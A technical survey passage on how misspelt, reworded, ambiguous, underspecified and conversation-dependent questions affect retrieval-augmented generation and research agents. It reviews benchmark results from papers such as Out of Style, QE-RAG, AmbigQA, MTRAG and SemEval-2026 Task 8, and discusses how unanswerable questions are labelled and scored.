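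All of these figures come from the organisation that built the chatbot, and an average over every topic can hide weak areas. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, by LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, describes an outside test in May 2026. The test used common tax questions, including who must file a tax return and who is exempt from new digital reporting rules. Some answers were encouraging, and others showed limitations.

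## How much do spelling mistakes and rewording cost?

In the comparisons in Warsaw, at Wix and in Denmark, users' questions differed from the benchmark's in topic, length and wording, and often in whether an answer existed. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers rephrase a test question and keep everything else the same, a controlled change they call a perturbation. In these experiments, typing errors lowered scores a lot. On six benchmarks, one system's answers scored about 42 out of 100 on correctly spelt questions and about 23 on misspelt ones. Polite or casual wording usually lowers scores much less.

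### Changing only the wording

The tester takes a question with a known answer, writes a second version that should have the same answer, and runs the system on both. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "when did the japanese river otter become extinct" becomes "when did the japanese river otter ecome extinct". The corpus, retriever, language model and reference answer stay the same, so the tester can attribute a difference in score to the missing letter.

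This reasoning holds only if the new question has the same answer as the old one. Cao and colleagues discarded rewrites whose vectors were too far from the original's, then had people read 250 of the remaining rewrites. About 95 percent of those kept the answer. The roughly 5 percent that didn't make the loss look larger than it is, because a system loses credit for correctly answering a slightly different question. One of the polite rewrites replaces "complex carbohydrates are stored in animals in the form of" with a request to explain how animals store them. The only sensible answer to the original is glycogen, but a system could also reasonably answer the rewrite by describing the liver and muscles.

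Some reported losses are percentages of the original score, which can make them sound worse than they are. The most striking figure from Cao and colleagues, a 40 percent fall in retrieval for informal questions, is a drop in score from about 0.25 to 0.15, or ten points.

### Why a misspelt word hurts the search

BM25 compares whole words, so one wrong letter has the same effect as leaving the word out. "Ecome" adds nothing to the right passage's score because the passage doesn't contain that spelling. The loss is small because "become" is common and has little weight. A typo in "otter" would do far more damage, because without that word, a passage about another extinct Japanese animal could score as high as the right one.

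Misspellings affect dense retrieval differently. Many dense retrievers are built on BERT, a language model that reads text using a fixed list of about 30,000 words and word pieces, each with its own learned vector. Common words are on the list, but a misspelling usually isn't, so the software splits it into shorter pieces that are. "Extnict", for instance, might become "ext", "nic" and "t". The network learned these pieces mainly from other words, so together they convey little about extinction. The question's vector shifts, its similarity to the right passage falls, and other passages may rank above it. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) found in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* that here too, it matters which word is misspelled.

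Researchers had partial remedies before RAG became common. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, made retrievers more robust by training them on misspelt queries too. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas combined this with contrastive learning, which trains the network to keep the vectors of a misspelt question and its correct version close together. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, replaced BERT with a model that builds each word's vector from its letters, so a typo no longer breaks the word into pieces. They also trained the retriever to score passages for a misspelt question as it would for the correct one. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022) later described this combination as the best dense method for typos. But most of the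 RAG systems in the newer studies used general-purpose retrievers without such training.

### Retriever or language model?

A wrong answer to a misspelt question can come from a failed search or from a language model that misinterpreted the question. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested these two causes separately. They replaced letters in 10 or 25 percent of a question's words with neighbouring letters on the keyboard, leaving function words such as "the" unchanged. The table gives Recall@5, the percentage of gold documents that appeared among the first five results, for BM25 and a dense retriever called BGE.

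| Test set | Retriever | Correct | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | BGE | 36.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | BM25 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Perçin and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that sparse retrieval withstands typos better. BM25, a sparse retriever, lost fewer points than BGE, a dense one, on the first two test sets, but it also started with lower scores. With typos in a quarter of the words, BM25 lost 52 percent of its original score on Natural Questions and BGE lost 47 percent. On BioASQ, BM25 lost 34 percent and BGE lost 23 percent. BM25 kept a slightly larger share of its score only on HotpotQA. On the most heavily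 misspelt version of Natural Questions, BGE still found twice as many gold documents as BM25, so typos would be a poor reason to switch to BM25 there.

Padding a question with unnecessary words can change which retriever is better. Perçin and colleagues had GPT-4o expand a short question about the date of the Cannes film festival into a long sentence about cinema, filmmakers and a picturesque city. On BioASQ, such padding cut BM25's recall from 45.2 to 25.0, but BGE's only from 36.1 to 33.0. BM25 ranks passages higher for matching any of the extra words, even irrelevant ones. A developer who tested only concise biomedical questions would pick BM25, which does worse than BGE on wordy ones.

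To test the language models alone, Perçin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B either no documents or only the correct ones. Typos made the answers much worse when the models had no documents. With the correct documents, the models mostly recovered, especially at the 10 percent level. This suggests that retrieval errors cause most of the damage in a full system. On Natural Questions, changes in final answers correlated with changes in retrieval (0.35 to 0.40 for typos, using BGE and Llama), while changes in the test with correct documents explained almost none of the variation. On padded biomedical questions, however, BGE's retrieval results barely changed but the answers got clearly worse, so wordy questions can also lead to worse answers when the model has the right passages.

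*Out of Style* also suggests that the search contributes to the loss. On PopQA, a set of simple questions about people, places and works, rewording lowered RAG systems' scores by an average of 22.5 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for the same language models answering without search.

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered the passages as well as the questions. They tested nine models on 6,000 synthetic questions about company filings, economic surveys and housing reports. GPT-4.1 scored 0.645 out of 1 when given the correct passage and an altered question, but 0.438 when given the original question and altered passages. The other eight models also did worse with altered passages. Zeng and colleagues conclude that documents are the weak point of RAG systems. However, the two scores measure rather different tasks. One of the alterations removes the answer from the passage,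 so the model must either produce the answer from its training or respond that the passage lacks it. The score for altered questions also leaves out the search stage, where typos do most of their damage, because the model always receives the correct passage.

### The cost per misspelt question

An average over a whole test set depends heavily on how many of its questions contain errors. *QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied that share by corrupting none, 20 percent or 40 percent of the questions in six question sets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The errors imitated keyboard slips, misread handwriting and common misspellings. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B then answered from three retrieved passages. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 41.84 with no errors to 38.04 with 20 percent of questions corrupted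 and 34.39 with 40 percent.

A fall of under four points at the 20 percent level sounds mild, but four fifths of those questions were unchanged. If the unchanged questions still averaged 41.84, the corrupted ones must have averaged

(38.04 − 0.8 × 41.84) / 0.2 = 22.8.

The same calculation for the 40 percent level gives 23.2. Each corrupted question therefore lost about 19 points, or nearly half its score. If 5 percent of a service's questions contained errors like these, its average score would fall by only about one point. People who often misspell words, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, would get much worse answers with little effect on that average.

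### Rewording a correctly spelt question

Cao and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on two dense retrievers and nine language models from 2024 with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For each dataset, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 5,000 questions in each of three ways: less formal, harder to read, and more polite. They also added typos, and translated questions into Afrikaans and back. The table shows how much of its original score the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, lost on two datasets. The "text match" columns count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word. For the other columns, GPT-5-mini acted as an LLM judge.

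| Change to the question | PopQA, text match | PopQA, judge | MS MARCO, text match | MS MARCO, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 19.3% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Translated and back | 33.7% | 35.6% | 27.5% | 15.2% |
| Harder to read | 16.3% | 19.4% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| Less formal | 10.7% | 11.8% | 20.7% | 4.1% |
| More polite | 7.4% | 6.8% | 16.6% | 1.8% |

On MS MARCO, informal or polite wording lowers text-matching scores, but most of that drop disappears when a judge reads the answers. The reference answers are often whole phrases, and a model may well answer a chatty question in different words that are equally correct, which text matching counts as errors. The original questions scored only about 0.2 on text matching, so a small change in score is a large percentage change. On PopQA, whose answers are mostly short names, the two measures agree closely, so the losses are harder to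 attribute to the scoring method.

Translating questions into another language and back did the most damage on both datasets, but it can change names as well as wording. In one example from *Out of Style*, the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey". The system then has to search for the ship under a misspelled name, and on a dataset full of rare names this could account for much of the loss. The human check allowed up to two wrong letters in a name and covered only Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, so nobody checked the translated PopQA questions by hand.

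Larger models reduced the loss from only some changes to the questions. On PopQA questions that were harder to read, the loss fell from 22 percent with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 16 percent with the 72-billion-parameter one. On translated questions, it stayed at about 33 percent. A better model can understand a convoluted question, but it can't make up for a passage that the search didn't return.

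### Systems that decide when to search

In the systems described so far, every question triggers one search. Adaptive RAG systems search only when the language model seems to need it, and may search several times for one question, so a change of wording can affect them at more points. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) studied two such systems. DRAGIN searches when the model's next-word probabilities suggest uncertainty. In Search-o1, the model writes its own search queries while it reasons.

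Jang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of six datasets and made six versions of each question: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelt and ungrammatical. Volunteers also wrote two versions each of 600 questions. With the originals, this makes 22,200 questions. (The paper also gives a total of 27,000, which would require human versions of all 3,000 originals.)

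Of the machine-made changes, spelling errors generally lowered accuracy the most. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts, they reduced the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Search-o1 and BM25 from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. Turning questions into statements or commands made little difference, and some rewordings raised accuracy.

The human versions often changed whether the system searched. On the worst dataset, at least one of the two rewrites reversed the decision for 55 percent of questions. Random variation in the model's output doesn't explain this, since the rate on SQuAD was about 45 percent even when the model always chose its most probable next word. A reversed decision doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because a model may search for something it already knows.

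*Out of Style* also tested Contriever, a dense retriever, in place of BM25, but this did not solve the problem. The next table shows accuracy with Contriever on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Model and system | Original | Human rewrites | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DRAGIN | 37.6 | 17.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Search-o1 | 20.2 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| QwQ-32B, DRAGIN | 26.6 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| QwQ-32B, Search-o1 | 59.2 | 43.4 | 45.8 |

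The human rewrites cover only 100 questions per dataset, and the paper doesn't specify whether the original scores in this table are for the same 100, so the exact gaps are uncertain. However, separate charts that compare matching questions also show losses on most datasets.

When a system searches repeatedly, a small early difference can grow. One question was which of two films had the director who was born earlier. When a volunteer reworded it, the system's first two searches barely changed. The third looked for the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* rather than a birth year, and the fourth looked for a Korean film director, although the film is Ethiopian. Across the human rewrites, searches that differed more from the original ones missed the gold documents more often (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and failure).

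### Are the injected errors realistic?

Software that inserts typos can produce questions that nobody would type. One of the misspelt questions from Jang and colleagues reads "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri (1996 Film )?" Five of its twelve words are wrong, including "ght" for "the" and "ar" for "of", which people seldom misspell so badly. Results on such questions probably overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors.

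The objection is weaker against the lighter setting that Perçin and colleagues used. Typos in 10 percent of the words mean about one typo in a typical question, and BGE still lost between 12 and 23 percent of its recall. However, the typos fell only on words that carry meaning, which makes them somewhat more harmful than random typos. Real misspellings would be a better test. Zhuang and Zuccon published a set of real misspelt queries with relevance judgments in 2022, but the RAG studies described here used injected errors instead.

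The human rewrites are another check on realism, because people wrote them without being told to make mistakes. The table shows accuracy for QwQ-32B with Search-o1 and BM25, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | Original | Human rewrites | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 38.2 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| TriviaQA | 77.6 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 41.2 | 59.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.0 |
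| HotpotQA | 60.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MuSiQue | 33.8 | 27.0 | 24.0 |

The Natural Questions scores varied too much between runs to be very informative. On the other five sets, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower on human rewrites and 6 to 13 points lower on misspelt questions, so ordinary rephrasing can lower accuracy about as much as heavy misspelling.

This doesn't show that ordinary typos hurt performance as much, because the rewrites differ from the originals in other ways. They are much shorter, and the instructions allowed volunteers to lose information as long as the answer still fitted. Some of the drop in performance therefore comes from missing details rather than wording. Sometimes the reference answer no longer fitted. The volunteer's version of the question about two films asks who was born first, but the reference answer is a film.

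The twelve volunteers were not typical users, either. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers working on language technology or a closely related field, and they saw the answer before they wrote. Someone who doesn't know the answer might leave out more, or use a word that appears in none of the documents. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers' rewrites may differ from the questions people ask unprompted.

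### Correcting the question before the search

The obvious fix is to have a language model correct the spelling before the search. Zhang and colleagues tried this and compared it with two methods they trained on misspelt questions. The table gives F1 averaged over the six datasets and both models.

| Method | No errors | 20% of questions misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 41.8 | 38.0 |
| Language model corrects the question | 27.9 | 26.9 |
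| Retriever trained on misspelt questions | 42.3 | 39.1 |
| That retriever plus trained correction | 42.3 | 40.2 |

Asking Llama 3 8B or Qwen2 7B to correct the question made results much worse, even when the question had no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues blame overcorrection, in which a model replaces an unusual but correct phrase, which could easily be a rare surname, with a more common one. But a loss of 14 points on correct questions is so large that the prompt or the software may also have contributed. A stronger model might do much better.

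The trained method first searches with the misspelt question, then passes the results to a language model trained to correct the question without answering it. If a name appears in the retrieved passages, the model can copy its spelling. The system then searches again with the corrected question. By the earlier calculation, this reduces the loss on a misspelt question from about 19 points to about 11. Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of artificial errors for training and testing, so the gain on real misspellings could be smaller.

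Cao and colleagues tested two fixes that need no special training on PopQA, using ModernBERT, the more robust of their two retrievers. HyDE, which searches with a hypothetical answer written by a language model, improved retrieval slightly for most kinds of rewording, but reduced it by 11 percent on translated questions and by 5 percent on the original questions. If most users type correctly, HyDE could easily make retrieval worse overall.

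Re-ranking worked better. A second model reads the question with each retrieved passage and reorders the list. This raised retrieval scores by about 17 percent on reworded questions and 7 percent on the originals, and final answers improved by 8.5 and 1.8 percent respectively. Re-ranking helps because a typo often pushes the right passage down the list without removing it. With Contriever, typos lowered the score by 22 percent when Cao and colleagues counted the first five passages, but by only 12 percent when they counted the first hundred. Scores on reworded questions were still lower than on the originals after re-ranking.

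The newest models that answered questions in these experiments, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from spring 2025. Today's models probably cope better with a misspelt question once they have the right passages. But a newer model can reduce the retrieval loss only if it also writes the search queries, because it could then correct misspellings such as "directer" without a separate step. Search-o1 already has the model write the queries, and QwQ-32B still lost almost 13 points to heavy misspelling, so developers would need to test a newer model on the clean and misspelt versions of each question before relying on it.

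## What happens when a question is ambiguous or leaves something out?

A tester who misspells or rewords a question tries to keep its answer the same, but many of the questions people ask have no single answer. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. "How long do I have to return this?" has only one meaning, but the answer may depend on what the customer bought and where. "Its address?" is unclear by itself, but it makes sense if the person has just asked who runs Apple.

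The best response also differs. A system can answer the Georgia question for both places in one line, which saves the user a second message. If a shop has two sets of return rules, the system can state both, but if there are twenty, it should ask what the customer bought. If asking would delay a long task or isn't possible, the system can state an assumption that the user can correct. For the Apple question, the system only has to restore the missing name from the conversation before searching.

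In *MTRAG-UN*, a set of test conversations (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), the form of the reference response depends on the number of options. If there are two or three, the response comments on each. If there are roughly four to eight, it only lists them, and if there are more, it asks what the user has in mind. It always ends by asking the user to choose.

### One reference answer for several readings

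Ambiguity is common even in benchmarks that assume one answer per question. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the open-domain version of Natural Questions. The workers found more than one answer for 47 percent of the training questions, 51 percent of the development questions and 56 percent of the test questions. The training figure is probably low because only one worker looked at each question, and the test figure may be high because the test set contains extra difficult questions.

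Few of these questions look ambiguous. One asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, and the answer is 4 November 2001 for the London premiere or 16 November for cinemas. In a sample of 100 development questions, only 23 percent were unclear about which person or thing they meant, as with Georgia, while 39 percent were unclear about which event they meant. One of these asks in which season two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry, which they do informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

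It is debatable whether all of this counts as ambiguity. Most people who ask about the Harry Potter film would be satisfied with the date it opened in cinemas. Two workers answering the same question often listed different answers, with an average F1 of 60.8 between their lists, so the "more than half" figure depends on how finely one separates the possible readings.

Grading ambiguous questions against a single reference answer can make a system's score too low or too high. Suppose 50 of 100 questions have two equally common readings, and a system knows every answer but picks a reading at random. It matches the reference on the 50 clear questions and about 25 of the others, so it scores about 75 without saying anything false. A second system, which has learned which reading the annotators usually chose, scores 100, although half the people asking the ambiguous questions wanted the other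 answer. A third system scores 50 because it answers the clear questions and asks the user to clarify the rest.

Some test sets accept several reference answers. The open-domain test set has answers from five annotators per question, and Min and colleagues report that any two agreed only 49.2 percent of the time, largely because of ambiguity. Some of the disagreement must also come from wording, since they compared the text of the answers. Accepting any of the five answers would keep some valid responses from being scored zero, but it would also reward a system for guessing a reading that the user didn't mean.

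Retrieval gives a model more facts but doesn't clarify what the user meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones, so the gap grew from 8 to 12 points.

When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models correctly flagged about 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The two Claude 3.5 models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5 percent of ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given retrieved passages. Su and Cardie had told the models to answer directly, which must partly explain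 why they so rarely asked for clarification, and all ten models are now old.

### Stating when each answer holds

Researchers have proposed two main alternatives to guessing. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question that a system could ask. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can cover the different readings of a question and state the "conditions" under which each applies. In the paper's example, the answer to "Who was the king of England in 1688?" is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it.

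The example needs another condition. Li and colleagues date William's accession to December 1688, but he accepted the crown in February 1689. The English at the time counted that February as part of 1688 because their year began in March.

The 200-question version of Li and colleagues' benchmark gives every system the same 20 Wikipedia passages per question. GPT-4o drafted the reference conditions, answers and citations, and human reviewers corrected them. Li and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: answering directly, listing conditions first, and answering with the reference conditions provided. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The results for three of the models follow.

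| Model | Direct answer | Model lists its own conditions | Model receives the reference conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Listing conditions roughly doubled the scores, but some of that gain probably comes from the format. The reference contains several answers, so a direct answer that is correct for one reading of the question still omits most of the reference. The reference conditions also reveal which answers are expected. The conditions that models generated themselves matched the reference poorly, averaging 0.31 to 0.32. Two larger models, GPT-4o and GLM4-Plus, typically scored 0.45 to 0.50.

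A system can also go too far in trying to cover every reading of a question. In their error analysis, Li and colleagues fault a model's response to "Who wrote Hamlet?" for leaving out alternative theories of authorship, though most people who ask that question would be better served by the answer "Shakespeare".

### Research agents that fill in the gaps

A wrong guess matters more when the answer is a long report. Deep research agents plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) measured what happens when the request leaves out details that the user cares about.

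Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent called DR Tulu to learn what people leave out of their questions. When an answer disappointed the researchers, they rewrote the question. Wen's team compared the first and final versions and found 176 pairs in which the final version added information. The first version lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or patient group, in 45 percent of these pairs. It lacked a precise term in 37 percent and a preference about the answer, such as a comparison the user wanted, in 33 percent.

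GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. The 1,922 incomplete versions this produced lack either one kind of detail or every kind the original had. The rewrites seem fairly natural. When GPT-4o had to tell similar rewrites from the researchers' own first attempts, it was right 58 percent of the time in one run and 54 percent in another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

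Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report against the complete question, using a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. The table shows the average scores. Each of the two middle columns covers only questions that had that column's kind of detail to remove.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
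| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.308 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.438 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.431 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.259 |
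| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.214 |

Removing every detail from the questions cut the agents' scores by 26 to 65 percent. This is a harsh test, because only 21 percent of the researchers' own first attempts lacked more than one kind of detail. Removing a single kind lowered scores less, and on ScholarQA-Bench the drop was often too small to distinguish from chance. Removing preferences usually had the smallest effect.

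One question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of tonsils was removed, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Vaguer wording occasionally helped. When "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", the agent still wrote about both substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

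Wen and colleagues conclude that agents with higher scores on complete questions generally lose more points. This holds on ResearchQA, where Tongyi DeepResearch scored highest and lost 0.51, while GPT-5.4 scored lowest and lost 0.40. On ScholarQA-Bench the order reversed, and GPT-5.4 scored highest and lost least. On DeepResearch Bench the top scorer lost most, but the other two lost about the same. An agent that covers more of a rubric has more points to lose. As a share of the original score, the losses on ResearchQA were nearly equal, and slightly larger for the weaker agents. With only three agents, it is safer to conclude that a high score on complete questions did not protect an agent from losing points.

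The agents rarely asked what the user meant. When all details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents did so in 2 percent or less. In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Sometimes they stated an assumption and carried on, but those reports usually lost more points than reports where the agent noticed nothing, probably because agents noticed only the larger gaps. Stating the assumption still lets the reader see at once that the report answers a different question.

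The scoring probably penalised GPT-5.4 for asking clarifying questions. No user was there to reply, so a clarifying question could meet little or none of the rubric. If all of its clarifying questions on ResearchQA scored zero, the reports it wrote averaged about 0.26, compared with the overall average of 0.215 in the table.

Checking the citations would not have revealed the damage. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. When all details were missing, citation precision went from 50.5 to 50.9 percent for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't cite sources in its reports. A well-supported report on lung bleeding passes a citation check even if the user asked about tonsils. The agents' searches offer a better warning sign, because when requests were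 incomplete, the agents jumped between subtopics more often and more of their search terms came from neither the user's question nor the documents they had read.

### Questions that depend on earlier turns

In a conversation, the detail missing from a question often appears a few turns earlier. For *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), 13 annotators held conversations with a working RAG system and corrected its retrieved passages and answers at every turn. They produced 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns, about Wikipedia articles, personal finance, US government pages and cloud software. Each of the 842 turns is a separate task, in which the system must use the conversation so far to respond to the latest message.

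The best retriever was Elser, a sparse retriever that learns how much weight to give each term. Katsis and colleagues had a language model rewrite each message as a self-contained question before the search, so that "its address?" became "What is the address of Apple Inc?" Even so, Elser's Recall@5 fell from 0.89 on opening questions to 0.47 on later ones.

Words like "its" explain little of this drop. Later questions that made sense without the conversation scored 0.48, and those that did not scored 0.42. The annotators' method may matter more. They started each conversation with a question taken from an existing dataset or written from a chosen document, so the opening questions resemble ordinary benchmark questions. After that, they had to keep moving to new passages, which they could find by searching for words from the answer, which the retriever never saw. The relevance judgments are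 also likely to miss some useful passages. A benchmark made only of opening questions would still give a developer a very optimistic idea of how the search performs in a chat.

Rewriting the question helped every retriever, raising Recall@5 from 0.49 to 0.52 for Elser and from 0.30 to 0.37 for the dense retriever BGE. Sending the whole conversation worked worse than sending only the last message, because the retriever often returned the same passages repeatedly.

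The gain from rewriting is clearer in MTRAG-UN, the later set of 666 tasks, each from a different conversation. Among the tasks used to test retrieval, 46 percent have questions that depend on earlier turns, compared with 18 percent of later questions in MTRAG. On MTRAG-UN's dependent questions, rewriting raised Elser's Recall@5 from 0.39 to 0.52, above the 0.46 it reached on self-contained questions after rewriting. A language model can therefore often work out what a question refers to in earlier turns without the user's help.

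Nearly all of the nine models that Katsis and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, also did better on the first question in a conversation than on later ones, even when given the correct passages. IBM's *MTRAGEval* page combines three measures of answer quality into one score per model. GPT-4o scored 0.60 with the correct passages and 0.53 with retrieved ones, while the human-corrected reference answers scored 0.89 and 0.81.

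Katsis and colleagues also had a language model generate 200 conversations from the same documents. These drew on an average of 4.6 different passages each, compared with 16.9 for the human conversations, and their questions averaged 13.7 words, compared with 8.6. Every model's answers scored higher for faithfulness on the synthetic conversations. The synthetic conversations had no reference answers, so nobody could compare the models' correctness on the two sets.

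### A contest on the difficult cases

MTRAG was the training data for a 2026 contest at SemEval, an annual series of language-technology competitions. The contest had three parts: retrieving passages, answering from passages supplied by the organisers, and retrieving passages and then answering from them (Rosenthal, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *SemEval-2026 Task 8*). The test questions came from MTRAG-UN, which was designed to include more questions that are underspecified, unanswerable or dependent on earlier turns.

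In *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Meng and Ilvovsky (2026) improved retrieval by combining question rewriting, hybrid retrieval and re-ranking, without training any model for the task. Their nDCG@5, which measures how well the first five results are ranked, was 0.545, compared with 0.480 for the organisers' strongest baseline. This score placed them third of 38 teams.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models for MTRAG-UN, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B, and instructed them to tell the user when a question needed more information. The models still tended to pick a plausible reading of an underspecified question and answer it. Prompts that demand a direct answer therefore can't be the only cause of the reluctance to ask that Su and Cardie observed.

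The winners of the second part, Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), had the same difficulty. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, seven models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Haiku, each wrote a response, and GPT-4o-mini chose the one that the passages supported best. Their overall score was 0.78, ahead of 25 other teams and the best baseline, which scored 0.64. They scored 0.79 on the 285 fully answerable questions but only 0.37 on the 78 underspecified ones.

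Bondarenko and colleagues think the selection method contributed, because the judge sometimes chose a confident, well-supported answer over a request for clarification. One of the seven models, GLM-4.6, scored 0.38 alone when its prompt included four worked examples, slightly above the system's 0.37. With written instructions instead of examples, it scored 0.34. The score partly measures overlap with a reference response, so a sensible clarifying question loses points if it offers different options from the reference. A score of 0.37 therefore doesn't mean that the system asked for clarification 37 percent of the time.

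A flaw in the test also inflated the overall score of 0.78. All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, while a real search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. Bondarenko and colleagues had their program reply "I don't have an answer" whenever the list of passages was empty, which earned full marks on all 97. They recommended that future tests include irrelevant passages.

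## When is a question unanswerable, and how is a refusal scored?

In the SemEval contest, every question labelled unanswerable came without passages. Other tests use the same label for questions that nobody could answer, or for questions whose answer is in the corpus but not in the search results. The label determines whether a refusal is scored as a success or a failure.

### Flawed questions, missing documents and failed searches

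Researchers use "unanswerable" in three senses. In the first, the question is defective or nobody knows the answer. In the second, the corpus lacks the answer. In the third, the corpus contains the answer, but the retrieved passages do not.

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,409 questions, includes one about the rap album that Taylor Swift released before she turned to pop. She had released no rap album, so adding documents to the corpus would not make the question answerable.

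A sound question can also be unanswerable because the corpus lacks the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds a test from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*, and one question is how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse. Players know the answer is 4, but the wiki first documented the item in July 2025, and the test's corpus holds only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Even if a developer added the newer pages, so that the corpus contained the answer, a search might still return only passages about leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. The language model would then have nothing to answer from until a better search found the right page.

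A search can also fail on questions that a benchmark counts as answerable. For 91 percent of the 700 answerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, the standard search returned the passage the question came from. For the other 63, a refusal may have been the right response to the passages retrieved, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

The most helpful response also differs from case to case. A system should correct the assumption about the rap album, tell the player that its documents don't cover copper armor, and search again if the page it needs can be found.

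A single "no answer" label can hide all these cases. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined 450 Natural Questions items for which the annotators unanimously found no answer on the given Wikipedia page. They classed 38 percent as ill-defined questions and 3 percent as having a false premise, such as which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 (the studio had postponed the sixth to 2009). Another 51 percent were valid questions that no single paragraph on the page answered. For the simple factual ones, Asai and Choi found about three quarters of the answers outside Wikipedia and about a fifth on another Wikipedia page. In the remaining 8 percent, the annotators had missed an answer that was on the page. One asks who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*. A system that answered "Vivica A. Fox" would be right, but a grader using the original label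 would mark it wrong for not refusing.

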